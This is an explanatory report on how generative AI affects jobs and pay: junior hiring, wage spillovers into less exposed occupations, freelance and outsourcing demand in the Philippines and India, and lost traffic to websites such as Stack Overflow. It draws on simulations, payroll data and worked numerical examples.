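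AI probably did not cause all of this growth, which began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Johnston and Makridis attribute the early gains to business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. But Chequer and colleagues report from Census Bureau surveys around that time that only 3% to 5% of firms used AI in production, though these firms employed 13% to 21% of workers. The pandemic may also have contributed. Johnston and Makridis adjusted for changes that affected a whole state or industry, but an industry may have recovered faster in states where more of its staff could work from home. Jobs that can be done from home are often ones that AI can help with.

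### Could seniors lose later if firms train fewer juniors?

Many professionals learn by doing simple work for senior colleagues, such as debugging code or reviewing legal documents. Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that AI may erode these lower rungs of the career ladder. It is too early to see the result, because most of the juniors firms did not hire in 2023 would not yet be in senior posts.

The economic risk is that training stops paying for itself. A law firm that trains a graduate gets useful document review in return. If AI does the review more cheaply, training becomes mainly a cost, and a rival may hire the graduate afterwards. Each firm can save money by recruiting experienced lawyers from others, but if every firm does this, the supply of them eventually shrinks.

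A 9% fall in the number of juniors need not cause a shortage of senior staff, however. Suppose 50 senior members of a profession retire each year, and 100 juniors finish their training, half of whom get senior posts. If only 91 finish, the profession can still fill all 50 posts by promoting 55% of them, so juniors who get hired would have a better chance of promotion. The profession would run short only if fewer than 50 finished, or if too few of them were good enough.

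If a shortage of experienced people did develop, today's seniors might benefit at first because they could ask for more pay. Clients would then pay more or wait longer. But seniors would have fewer people to delegate to, and partners who hoped to retire by selling their share of the firm to younger colleagues would find fewer buyers.

AI could reduce the problem by helping people learn faster. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support and, less clearly, office work. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may give newcomers expertise they lack, though people who have just changed jobs may simply find chatbots more useful. The pattern did not appear among accountants or teachers, who need years of formal education before they can start.

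## Do wages change in occupations that AI barely touches?

When accounting firms hire fewer clerks, pay can rise or fall in occupations whose work AI can hardly do, such as driving or caring for the elderly. People who would have been clerks compete for these jobs, which pushes pay down, but clients who save on accounting may also buy more deliveries or care, which pushes it up.

Suppose 100 people who would otherwise have been clerks become delivery drivers in a region that already has 2,000, raising the supply of drivers by 5%. If employers hire 2% more drivers for every 1% fall in pay, pay has to fall by 2.5% for all the newcomers to find work. If people also order more deliveries, so that employers want 3% more drivers at the old pay, pay falls by only 1%. If employers want 7% more, pay rises by 1%, though it would have risen by 3.5% without the newcomers.

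Many of the newcomers may be young people who never worked as clerks, like the women who found other jobs when telephone exchanges became mechanical.

### How mobility spreads a loss of pay

Most estimates of AI's ripple effects come from simulations. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, built a general-equilibrium model in which AI makes the output of some occupations cheaper to produce. In the simplest version, pay in an exposed occupation changes relative to pay in any other occupation as follows:

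change in relative wage = (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1) × change in relative unit cost

The changes are in logarithms, which are close to percentages when they are small. The result depends on three elasticities:

- σ measures how easily employers can replace workers with AI. If workers become 1% more expensive relative to AI, employers use σ% fewer workers relative to AI.
- ψ measures how strongly customers respond to prices. If an occupation's output becomes 1% cheaper relative to that of others, customers buy ψ% more of it relative to the rest.
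- κ measures how readily workers change occupation. If one occupation's pay rises by 1% relative to another's, the number of people in it rises by κ% relative to the other.

If σ is larger than ψ, employers replace workers faster than extra sales create work for them, so the exposed occupation's relative pay falls. It rises if ψ is larger. Mobility determines how large the pay gap becomes but doesn't affect its direction.

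For scientific technicians, such as laboratory staff, Carpena and Galle set σ at 2.51 and ψ at 1.34. If the technicians' work becomes 10% cheaper relative to that of mechanics, their relative pay changes as follows:

| Mobility between occupations | κ | (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1) | Technicians' pay relative to mechanics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in effect | 1 | 0.47 | −4.8% |
| Estimate for middle-aged US workers | 3.6 | 0.23 | −2.4% |
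| Completely free | infinite | 0 | no change |

The lowest possible value of κ is 1. At that value, people who switch occupations are so much less productive in their new job that the effective supply of labour to each occupation doesn't change.

If nothing stops workers from switching occupations, AI still affects mechanics' pay. Technicians become mechanics until neither job offers a better deal, so pay in both changes by the same percentage. The formula doesn't show whether pay rises or falls, because that depends on how much AI adds to total income.

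### A simulation of the whole US labour market

The full model covers nine broad occupations and 270 groups of workers, who differ in age, sex, education and region. It divides the occupations into routine and non-routine sets. Workers can move between occupations, but usually less easily from one set to the other. Older workers are the least mobile, especially between the sets.

In the simulation, real wages rise in all nine occupations. They rise by 4.8% for mechanics and transport workers, who are the least exposed to AI, and by 3.5% for scientific technicians and 3.6% for administrative staff, who are the most exposed. The technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5%, for example from 6% of all workers to 5.85%. The share of mechanics and transport workers rises by almost 1.5%.

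The occupation that AI barely touches therefore takes in newcomers and still gets the largest pay rise. Its workers benefit because AI makes many of the things they buy cheaper and because demand for their work grows as total income rises. The newcomers limit that gain, but their departure from exposed occupations supports pay there. In a second version, which allows for unemployment and changes in working hours, average real income rises by 8.8%, with gains of 9.3% for people who did not finish high school and 8.6% for those with a postgraduate degree.

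Carpena and Galle took many of their inputs from studies of older technologies. Nobody has directly measured σ for language models in each occupation, so they assumed a range from 0.9 to 3, based mainly on computers, communications equipment and industrial robots. They placed each occupation within this range using data on how often people hand tasks over to Claude rather than work on them with its help. The value of ψ comes from a study of business equipment in general. The estimates of κ come from changes in US employment between 2000 and 2007 and are imprecise. For middle-aged workers, the standard error is about 3, nearly as large as the estimate.

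The size of the productivity gain does come from a study of generative AI. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with access to GPT-4 finished tasks 25.1% faster, and Carpena and Galle scaled this figure up or down by each occupation's exposure. But one experiment with consultants is weak evidence about the whole economy, and the model assumes these gains occur. If σ for technicians were below 1.34 instead of 2.51, AI would tend to raise their relative pay.

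### Who gains in other simulations?

Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, also expect AI to favour less exposed manual work. Using data since the nineteenth century, they found that twentieth-century innovation shifted demand towards better-educated, better-paid and more female occupations. Their model predicts that AI will partly reverse this shift. Over the next decade, demand for workers in the most educated occupations will fall by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated ones, or about 6% in total. Demand for clerks and technicians will fall by 0.85% a year relative to middle-paid occupations, and demand for managers by 0.59%.

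These predictions assume that AI can replace workers in thinking tasks that take less than a year to learn, and can partly replace them in those that take one to five years. They also assume that AI becomes 14% cheaper every year, as computers did. The agreement with Carpena and Galle is weaker evidence than it appears, because both models take their value for customers' response to prices (1.34) from the same earlier study. The results also concern labour demand rather than wages. As Schmidt and colleagues point out, demand for an occupation can grow while some of its workers fall behind because they lack the skills to use the new technology.

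*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) emphasises a different effect, the simplification of tasks. In its model, AI can do a task, speed it up or simplify it. Simplifying a task lowers the skill it requires, which helps weaker workers most. For example, someone who writes poorly might become able to draft a contract with AI, while an experienced lawyer gains little. The paper uses a long-running survey of Americans to estimate how workers choose jobs and build skills, and language models to rate what AI can do for each task.

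In a scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%. The ratio of high pay (90th percentile) to low pay (10th percentile) falls by 24%. If high earners made five times as much as low earners before, they would make 3.8 times as much afterwards. Administrative occupations shrink, while construction and manufacturing become more important.

However, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most. In Althoff and Reichardt's simulation, an occupation can grow because AI makes it easier to enter, and the extra competition then holds down pay. In Carpena and Galle's, mechanics and transport workers instead gain both employment and relative pay, because demand for their work rises. Job growth alone therefore does not show that the people already in an occupation are doing well.

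The average wage gain also depends on how many people use AI. Althoff and Reichardt first assumed that everyone does. When they added adoption costs, which are highest for less skilled workers, the average gain shrank from 28% to 0.3%, though the pay ratio still fell by 15%. With so little extra income, spending would rise less and do much less to protect workers in unexposed jobs from new competition.

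Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, simulated the German labour market and found that workers move in the opposite direction. The model uses employment records from 1998 to 2021 to estimate how well different types of worker do in 34 occupations. It then assumes that AI does some tasks at no cost and workers spend all their time on the rest. In finance and accounting, AI does 61% of tasks, so workers who remain equally productive in the other tasks can produce 1 / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 2.6 times as much. Their pay falls only if the price of that output drops by more than 61%.

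In Koca's simulation, prices fall by less than productivity rises, because customers readily switch to whatever becomes cheaper. The largest flow of workers is therefore from manufacturing and construction into business, law and administration, the most exposed group of occupations. In Carpena and Galle's terms, this resembles a case where ψ is larger than σ. A builder would then face less competition for work.

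Wage gains also depend on how well workers can do jobs other than their present one. Wages rise on average, but generalists, who are about equally good at many jobs, gain relative to specialists, because a specialist who leaves an occupation loses the advantage that made it worth choosing.

### Which jobs can former office workers do?

A model with a few broad occupations can exaggerate how easily people move between jobs. Carpena and Galle put scientific technicians and mechanics in the same non-routine set, and administrative staff and machine operators in the same routine set. Dividing workers into 270 groups partly corrects for this, because a group that starts with few mechanics sends few people into that job. But within a group, the model doesn't measure how similar two jobs are.

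The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations' labour agency, uses a map by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that links occupations with overlapping work activities. Highly exposed occupations in administration, law and finance form dense clusters near the centre. If accountants or paralegals lose work, they can most easily compete for jobs in auditing, compliance, office administration or project coordination. Manual, care and craft occupations are near the edge and have few links to the exposed clusters, so the ILO expects them to receive fewer spillovers.

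If the map is right, Carpena and Galle's simulation may overstate how many former office workers move into manual jobs. Mechanics' pay could then rise by more than 4.8%, while pay in jobs close to accounting would be lower than simulated. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI, so their workers could face new software as well as more competition for jobs.

But the map covers only competition from people with similar skills. Even if no former accountants become mechanics, a mechanic can get more work because customers are richer, or less because displaced workers nearby are spending less.

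Skill similarity also matters less for people who haven't trained yet. An accountant with 20 years' experience is unlikely to become an electrician, but a school-leaver can choose either career. Since the employment gap in exposed occupations is mainly among young workers, manual and care jobs may attract more newcomers than the map suggests, if there are enough training places.

### When AI lets outsiders into expert jobs

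AI can also draw people out of less exposed occupations by making expert jobs easier to enter. It might let a nurse practitioner make some diagnoses that once required a doctor, or a paralegal prepare documents that once required a lawyer. Doctors and lawyers would then face more competition. If AI similarly helped waiters or cleaners move into office jobs, those who stayed would become scarcer and could ask for higher pay.

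Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, estimated how many more people could qualify for each job because of AI. They had language models rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without an AI assistant. They removed the tasks that AI could do alone and calculated how many more workers would meet the new requirement.

Suppose an occupation requires an expertise score of 70, and AI lowers this to 60. If 15% of workers score between 60 and 70, the pool of qualified people grows by 15% of the workforce. If a more demanding occupation's requirement falls from 95 to 85, and 3% of workers score in that range, the pool grows by only 3% of the workforce. In the actual estimates, too, the number of newly qualified people is largest below the very top, so the most expert workers keep most of their protection from competition.

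In Hosseini and Lichtinger's first simulation, AI also makes workers more productive, especially in expert jobs. Low-paid workers become only slightly more productive, but their wages rise because some of their colleagues move into better-paid jobs. Wage inequality between occupations still increases because the lower barriers offset only part of the gains at the top. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, by contrast, inequality falls because AI affects relative pay mainly by simplifying tasks, while automating tasks or speeding them up has little effect.

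A second simulation leaves out the productivity gains and follows only the effect of easier retraining over time. It accounts for some moves being easier than others. For example, a nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer. Wage inequality between occupations eventually falls by about 9%, and roughly 80% of that fall happens in the first nine years. Pay rises modestly in low-wage service occupations as workers leave them, while newcomers push down pay in well-paid office and professional jobs.

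These results depend on language models' judgements of how much AI lowers the expertise a task requires, and those judgements are hard to check. The simulations also leave out new tasks and do not model how fast employers adopt AI. Licensing requirements can keep people out of an occupation even if AI makes the work easier.

A study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job advertisements in 39 countries, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that advertised wages rose where automation increased the expertise a job required, but not where it reduced it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users in Denmark were more likely to have changed occupation. Neither finding shows that workers left low-paid service jobs in large enough numbers to raise pay there.

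### Are workers moving to less exposed jobs?

Employers have shifted their recruitment towards work that is less exposed to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) finds that the average exposure of job postings fell after ChatGPT's release. Observed job characteristics explain part of this fall, and changes in the mix of occupations account for about 90% of that part. But less exposed occupations can make up a larger share of postings without any increase in their number, if postings for more exposed occupations fall faster.

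The clearest change among workers is that fewer young people enter exposed occupations. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses US survey data through the first half of 2026. In occupations where exposure grew by one standard deviation more after early 2023, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, and by about 10% among those without a college degree. The unemployment rate of young people in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that fewer entered rather than that more lost their jobs. But this rate classifies people by their last job, so it misses graduates who have never had one.

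Few of these surveys show where the missing entrants went. The payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a hint that some took less exposed jobs instead. Young workers' employment fell by 11% in exposed occupations, a loss equal to about 0.46% of all jobs in the sample, and rose by 10% in less exposed ones, a gain equal to about 0.32%. If it had grown in the less exposed occupations by 6%, the rate for the whole sample, the gain would still have been about 0.19%. Only the remaining 0.13% is a possible sign that young people took less exposed jobs in place of exposed ones.

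There is also no clear evidence that young people in exposed jobs are leaving them for less exposed ones. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows people aged 22 to 25 from one month to the next. About 5.5% of those in the most exposed fifth of occupations moved to a less exposed one each month. This rate later rose by 0.9 percentage points relative to workers aged 30 to 49, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +2.1. The data are compatible with anything from no change to a rise of more than a third.

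### What has happened to pay?

Pay has fallen in exposed occupations relative to others. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares US occupations within industries such as finance, information and professional services. By 2025, median hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by 4.9% in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 10th. By the first half of 2026, the relative fall was 8.7% for advertised pay and 10.8% for starting pay. Much of the starting-pay data comes from a statistical model, while the advertised pay is stated by employers.

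The size of the gap is uncertain. Azar and colleagues weighted the government data to make more and less exposed occupations more comparable. Without those weights, the average effect since ChatGPT's release is about a quarter as large, though still statistically significant. They also adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home, and for changes that affected a whole industry or firm.

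Exposed workers have also become less likely to change employers. The share who moved directly to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the exposed occupation, comparing the same two levels of exposure. That difference is 29% of the earlier average. The share who left for a long spell without work did not change measurably. A direct move can be to the same occupation at another firm, so these figures don't show how many workers moved into less exposed work. But there is no evidence here that exposed workers are leaving in large numbers to compete for other jobs.

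The measured pay gap is larger than the 1.3 percentage points between technicians and mechanics in Carpena and Galle's simulation. This may be because workers are less mobile than in the model, or need more time to move. Low mobility probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because even a complete lack of mobility only about doubles the gap in the simple formula. The two comparisons also cover different jobs.

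The 4.9% is a relative effect, so it doesn't show whether pay in less exposed jobs rose or fell. Azar and colleagues warn that spillovers may have affected occupations with low exposure. Their data also leave out construction, manufacturing, health care and restaurants, where many people who avoid office work would look for jobs.

One of their results concerns less exposed workers directly. Among the least exposed fifth of workers, 1% more pay reduced departures by about 1.9% before ChatGPT, but by only 1.4% afterwards. Among the most exposed fifth, the reduction shrank from 5.2% to 2.9%. When workers respond less to pay, employers can hold it down with less risk of losing staff. The change among the least exposed could be due to more competition from former office workers or to the end of the hiring boom after the pandemic.

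None of these studies isolates the effect of newcomers on pay in the occupations they enter. Researchers could do so by comparing occupations that are equally unexposed to AI but differ in how many workers usually move into them from exposed occupations. The effect is probably small so far. If all the missing young workers in the payroll data, at most about 0.9% of employment, had found jobs in less exposed occupations, they would have increased the labour supply there by perhaps 1% to 2%. If employers responded to pay as they do in the delivery-driver example, wages would be 0.5% to 1% lower, before counting any increase in demand. Such a small change over three and a half years would be hard to separate from the effects of inflation, minimum wages or immigration. The effect could be larger in entry-level jobs, where young newcomers are concentrated.

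## What happens to contractors, outsourcing firms and online publishers?

When a firm uses AI instead of a freelancer or an outsourcing company, it simply stops ordering work from them, and the people who lose that work may live in another country. Website owners can similarly lose income if people get an answer from a chatbot and never open the page it came from.

### How much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance work?

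Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, tracked firms' spending directly, using data from Ramp, where Stevens works. Ramp is a US company that processes other firms' card payments and bills. The data cover what thousands of firms paid each quarter, from mid-2021 to autumn 2025, to online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr and to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Every firm in the comparison had bought freelance work through a marketplace in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

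Between late 2021 and autumn 2025, the marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used a marketplace in spring 2022 spent nothing on any marketplace three years later.

These trends could have separate causes, so Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces in spring 2022. Stevens reasoned that heavy users of freelancers had the most to gain from trying AI. By autumn 2025, the share spent on freelancers had fallen by 15 percentage points more among the heaviest users than among the lightest, and the share spent on AI had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent an extra 3 cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work. In the next group, the figure was 30 cents.

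The 3 cents is approximate. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents, and Stevens also describes the saving as 20- to 25-fold, which works out to 4 or 5 cents. On any of these figures, the AI company receives only a small part of what the freelancer loses. The bookkeeper would lose the full $15,000 that the accounting firm used to pay each tax season, and the firm would spend $450 more on AI at 3 cents per dollar, or $4,500 more at 30 cents. The firm and its clients would share the rest, minus costs that the data don't link to AI, such as pay for staff who set up and check the software. Stevens also left out AI from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

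AI probably didn't cause the whole fall in freelance spending. Suppose a start-up paid a freelancer $10,000 for a website in spring 2022. That would put it among the heaviest users of freelancers, but it wouldn't need a second website in 2025 even if ChatGPT didn't exist. The share that the heaviest users spent on freelancers was already falling between late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. If half of the later fall had nothing to do with AI, these firms would have spent 6 cents on AI, rather than 3, for each dollar of freelance work it replaced. The 30-cent estimate is also uncertain, because the fall in freelance spending behind it is statistically significant only in the final quarter.

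### Which freelancers lost work?

Spending records don't show what the freelancers did. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, used over 3 million job postings from a large freelance platform between January 2021 and September 2023. They grouped the postings into 116 types of work, then used a language model and their own judgement to sort the types by what the first version of ChatGPT could do:

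| Type of work | What ChatGPT could do | Change in postings | Change relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable (12 types, such as blog writing and translation) | Let a non-expert do the job about as well | −11% | −24% |
| Complementary (59 types, such as programming) | At least halve an expert's time, but not replace the expert | +12% | −5%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Unaffected (45 types, such as graphic design) | Help only a little | +17% | – |

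The −11% comes from multiplying the other two figures for substitutable work (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues report −7% because they subtracted one percentage from the other.

Most of the loss was in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less. Postings for "About us" pages fell by 59% and for property descriptions and similar texts by 52%, while blog writing fell by 20%. Demand for people who build AI-powered chatbots nearly tripled, but a freelancer who wrote short web pages couldn't easily take one of those jobs.

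Novices did worse than experienced freelancers in complementary work. Clients can state in a job posting that they are willing to hire someone inexperienced at a low price. After ChatGPT's release, these postings grew by about 14% in complementary work and 34% in unaffected work, a relative decline of about 15% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 26%). Postings for intermediate and veteran freelancers showed no measurable relative change.

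This seems to conflict with experiments in which AI helped inexperienced workers most. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that the findings are compatible because a client whose own junior staff become more productive with AI has less need for cheap novice freelancers. The effect has so far involved few jobs, since only 8% of postings for complementary work were open to novices.

The comparison would exaggerate the damage if clients used their savings on writing to buy more illustrations. This is less of a concern for graphic design, because Teutloff and colleagues found similar results when they left it out.

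Other studies of the first year also found large losses. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues, which found that postings for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Demirci and colleagues classed coding as work that AI automates, while Teutloff and colleagues classed most of it as complementary to AI. Both can be partly right, because demand fell for some kinds of web programming and rose for machine learning.

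Freelancers who kept looking for work faced more competition. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, applicants per substitutable job rose by about 22% relative to unaffected work, because there were fewer jobs rather than more applicants. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) also found that demand fell at once while freelancers left the market slowly, and estimated that the value of transactions fell by 31.5%. Freelancers in Nairobi reported growing competition in Latif's *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (2026), but the survey covered only 52 people.

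The effect on pay is less clear. Clients' stated budgets for substitutable jobs fell by an estimated 12% relative to unaffected ones, but the margin of error includes both no change and a fall of almost a quarter. According to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the jobs that remained in exposed categories tended to be more complex and better paid. Average pay per job can rise in this way even if no freelancer earns more. If a writer used to get two $50 jobs and one $500 job a month, and the small jobs disappear, the average job rises from $200 to $500 while the writer's income falls by $100.

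The most recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by staff at OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject. The report compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork postings in the first half of 2026, down from about 1.8% of postings a year earlier. Video and animation gained 1.4 percentage points, reaching 10% of postings.

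If ChatGPT is replacing freelancers, types of work for which people use it relatively often should lose share on Upwork, and those for which people use it less should gain share. This was true of 43 of 63 types of work, while the other 20 moved in the opposite direction. Many things besides AI affect these shares. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings fell across Upwork as a whole, and postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast.

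Chin and colleagues also found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for others in the same category and month. In AI-related projects, clients ask for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. The budgets may be higher partly because the projects are larger, and they show what clients offered rather than what freelancers received.

### Outsourced work in the Philippines

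Large outsourcing companies sell some of the same services as freelancers, but clients can't drop them as quickly because their contracts usually last for years. In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourcing businesses earned $40 billion and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The largest part of the industry, which includes the call centres, added roughly 60,000 workers that year.

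Employment growth has slowed since ChatGPT's release. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment grew by 8.2% in 2023 and 4.4% in 2025, while The Straits Times puts the 2025 figure at 3.7%. If AI let each worker handle much more business, revenue should have grown far faster than employment. It grew only 1 percentage point faster in 2023 and between 0.6 and 1.3 points faster in 2025, depending on which employment figure is right. The slowdown therefore came mostly from weaker sales growth. But if prices fell, each worker could have done more work without a matching rise in revenue.

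The industry's own forecasts have also become less optimistic. In July 2026, its trade association cut its targets for 2028. The revenue range in the table comes from Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*:

| | 2025, reported | 2028, old target | 2028, new low forecast | 2028, new high forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1.9 million | 2.5 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
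| Revenue | $40 billion | $59 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Revenue per worker | $21,100 | $23,600 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

Revenue per worker is almost the same in the old target and both new forecasts, if the low revenue figure is paired with the low employment figure and the high with the high. The association now expects fewer jobs mainly because it expects lower sales, not because it expects to need fewer workers per dollar of sales. AI could be one reason for the weaker sales, since clients may use it instead of a call centre. Another could be a bill before the US Congress to keep call centres in the country. Clients may postpone expansion abroad before any restriction takes effect, according to the Straits Times article.

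Employment totals can also hide losses. Philippine law lets companies suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them, known as "floating status". If the official count includes these workers, it overstates how many people are working. Ammachchi reports allegations that one American company, TTEC, put at least 1,500 call-centre employees on floating status. Former employees said a client had ended its contract, so AI was not necessarily the cause.

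### India and the price of a contract

Contract prices largely determine who benefits when AI makes outsourced work faster. Suppose an Indian company charges an American bank $30,000 a year for each of 100 software testers, and each tester costs the company $22,500. The bank pays $3 million a year, and the company keeps $750,000 of that as profit. An AI tool that costs almost nothing then lets 80 testers do the same work.

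If the bank still pays per tester, its bill falls to $2.4 million and it receives the whole saving. The company's profit falls to $600,000, which is still 25% of revenue. If the contract instead fixes a price for the finished work, the company still receives $3 million and its profit rises to $1.2 million, until the bank renegotiates. In either case, 20 testers are no longer needed unless the company finds 25% more work.

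Indian IT companies report pressure of this kind. A BNP Paribas report on 15 of them found that clients were asking for a share of the productivity gains, which was pushing prices down, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). The ratings agency Crisil also links AI to lower prices and renegotiated contracts, according to IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). Neither measured how much prices fell. Crisil also blames weak client spending and uncertainty in the United States and Europe for the sector's slowdown, which has lasted four years and so began before most firms used generative AI.

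Revenue from older services seems to be shrinking at one large company, Infosys. AI work rose from 8.2% to 10.5% of its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Gandharv, 2026, *Infosys Q2 Earnings*), while total revenue grew by 1.2% (EconoTimes, 2026, *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth*). For every $100 of revenue in the earlier quarter, AI work therefore grew from $8.20 to about $10.60, and everything else shrank from $91.80 to $90.60, a fall of 1.3% in three months. Some of this shift could be relabelling, because companies decide for themselves what to call AI work.

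Profit margins have held up. They were 24% at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of these companies, and 21% at Infosys, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*. The companies didn't necessarily keep the savings from AI, as the testers' example shows. A weaker rupee also helped, because they earn much of their revenue in dollars and pay many of their staff in rupees.

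Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that employment at the five largest companies grew by 16,055 between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure was low mainly because TCS had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. The five companies employ roughly 1.5 million people, so their workforce grew by about 1.1% in half a year. The annual rate, a little over 2%, is in line with the industry's revenue growth of 2% to 4%, so there is no sign yet that the companies can grow without hiring.

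New graduates filled 60% to 65% of the additional jobs, but a recruitment executive told Business Standard that layoffs exceeded replacement hires among workers with five to 12 years' experience in routine maintenance, testing and support. In the United States, by contrast, firms that adopted AI cut back on juniors. Indian companies may simply prefer graduates because they cost less, and one recruiter's account is much weaker evidence than payroll records.

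Forecasts for India are gloomier than the employment figures. Crisil expects slow revenue growth until at least March 2028. Nasscom, India's IT trade association, warns that AI could shrink the traditional markets for software maintenance, infrastructure services and call centres, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

### When people get the answer without visiting the source

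Customers pay freelancers and outsourcing companies for their work, but many websites give their material away and earn money from visits, through advertising, subscriptions or sales of something else. Others depend on visitors' contributions. A chatbot may have learned from a page in training, or may look it up and summarise it when someone asks a question. Either way, the user can get what they wanted without visiting the site, and its owner or community gets nothing unless the AI company pays for a licence.

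The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. At those rates, 100,000 searches would bring websites 15,000 visits without summaries and about 9,000 with them. If sites earn $20 in advertising per thousand visits, their income would fall from $300 to $180.

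The true effect of the summaries may be smaller. Google showed them more often when people searched with full questions, and people may have clicked less after those searches anyway, because a line or two of text was enough to answer them. News publishers have also lost readers to video and social media, so a fall in a newspaper's total traffic doesn't show how much of the loss AI caused.

The evidence is stronger for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions and volunteers answer them. Its activity had been declining for years before ChatGPT, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate AI's effect. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT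 was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites.

Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and the average quality of posts, as rated by other users, didn't measurably change, so the site lost more than beginners' already-answered questions. A slump in hiring at American technology companies may explain part of the fall, since it would have affected the comparison sites less. But the pattern across programming languages also suggests that AI contributed. Teutloff and colleagues note that JavaScript, HTML and CSS, which programmers use to build websites, were among the most affected languages both on Stack Overflow and in freelance work.

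The loss extends to people who don't use AI. When someone posts a question on Stack Overflow, thousands of others may later find the answer through a search engine, but nobody else sees the exchange if that person asks a chatbot instead. AI companies may lose too, because their models learned from such public answers, and none exist yet for a new programming tool.

Open-source projects have a similar problem. Their code is free, and some maintainers earn a living by selling related products to people who read the instructions on their website. Tailwind, a popular tool for designing web pages, works this way. In January 2026, its founder, Adam Wathan, said that visits to the instructions had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, although more people than ever were using the tool. Revenue had fallen by almost 80%, and the company had laid off three of its four engineers.

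Lost visits can't explain all of Tailwind's 80% fall in revenue. If each visit had still brought in as much money, revenue would have fallen by only 40%. AI can also produce page designs like those Tailwind sells, so the remaining visitors had less reason to buy. This is one company's account of its own decline, and it doesn't show how open-source projects in general have fared. Most of them earn nothing from visitors, and AI can help their maintainers write and test code.

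### How gains and losses reach other countries

Freelancers and outsourcing companies in poorer countries can lose orders when their clients adopt AI, but people in those countries can also gain from cheaper imports. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimated the net effect on incomes with a general-equilibrium model of 76 economies that trade with one another. They first calculated how much AI would raise each industry's productivity over ten years:

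productivity gain = gain on exposed tasks × share of tasks exposed × rise in AI adoption

The model uses a 30% productivity gain on exposed tasks, based on experiments in work such as customer service and programming. If half of an industry's tasks are exposed and the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points, the industry's productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%. The model then calculates how prices, trade and incomes respond.

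Foreign AI use makes a country's imports cheaper, but it also lowers the price of whatever the country exports in competition with AI users. Suppose a country sells $100 million of bookkeeping abroad each year and spends the money on imports. It doesn't adopt AI, but other countries do, and the world price of bookkeeping falls by 20% while the price of the country's imports falls by 10%. Its export income drops to $80 million, which buys only 89% of what it used to import (80 / 90). If the country had instead exported copper at an unchanged price, it could have bought 11% more (100 / 90).

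The bookkeeping country can recover by adopting AI. If its bookkeepers then do 25% more work and sell all of it, export income returns to $100 million and the country also imports 11% more. This recovery requires foreign clients to keep buying the country's bookkeeping rather than using AI themselves.

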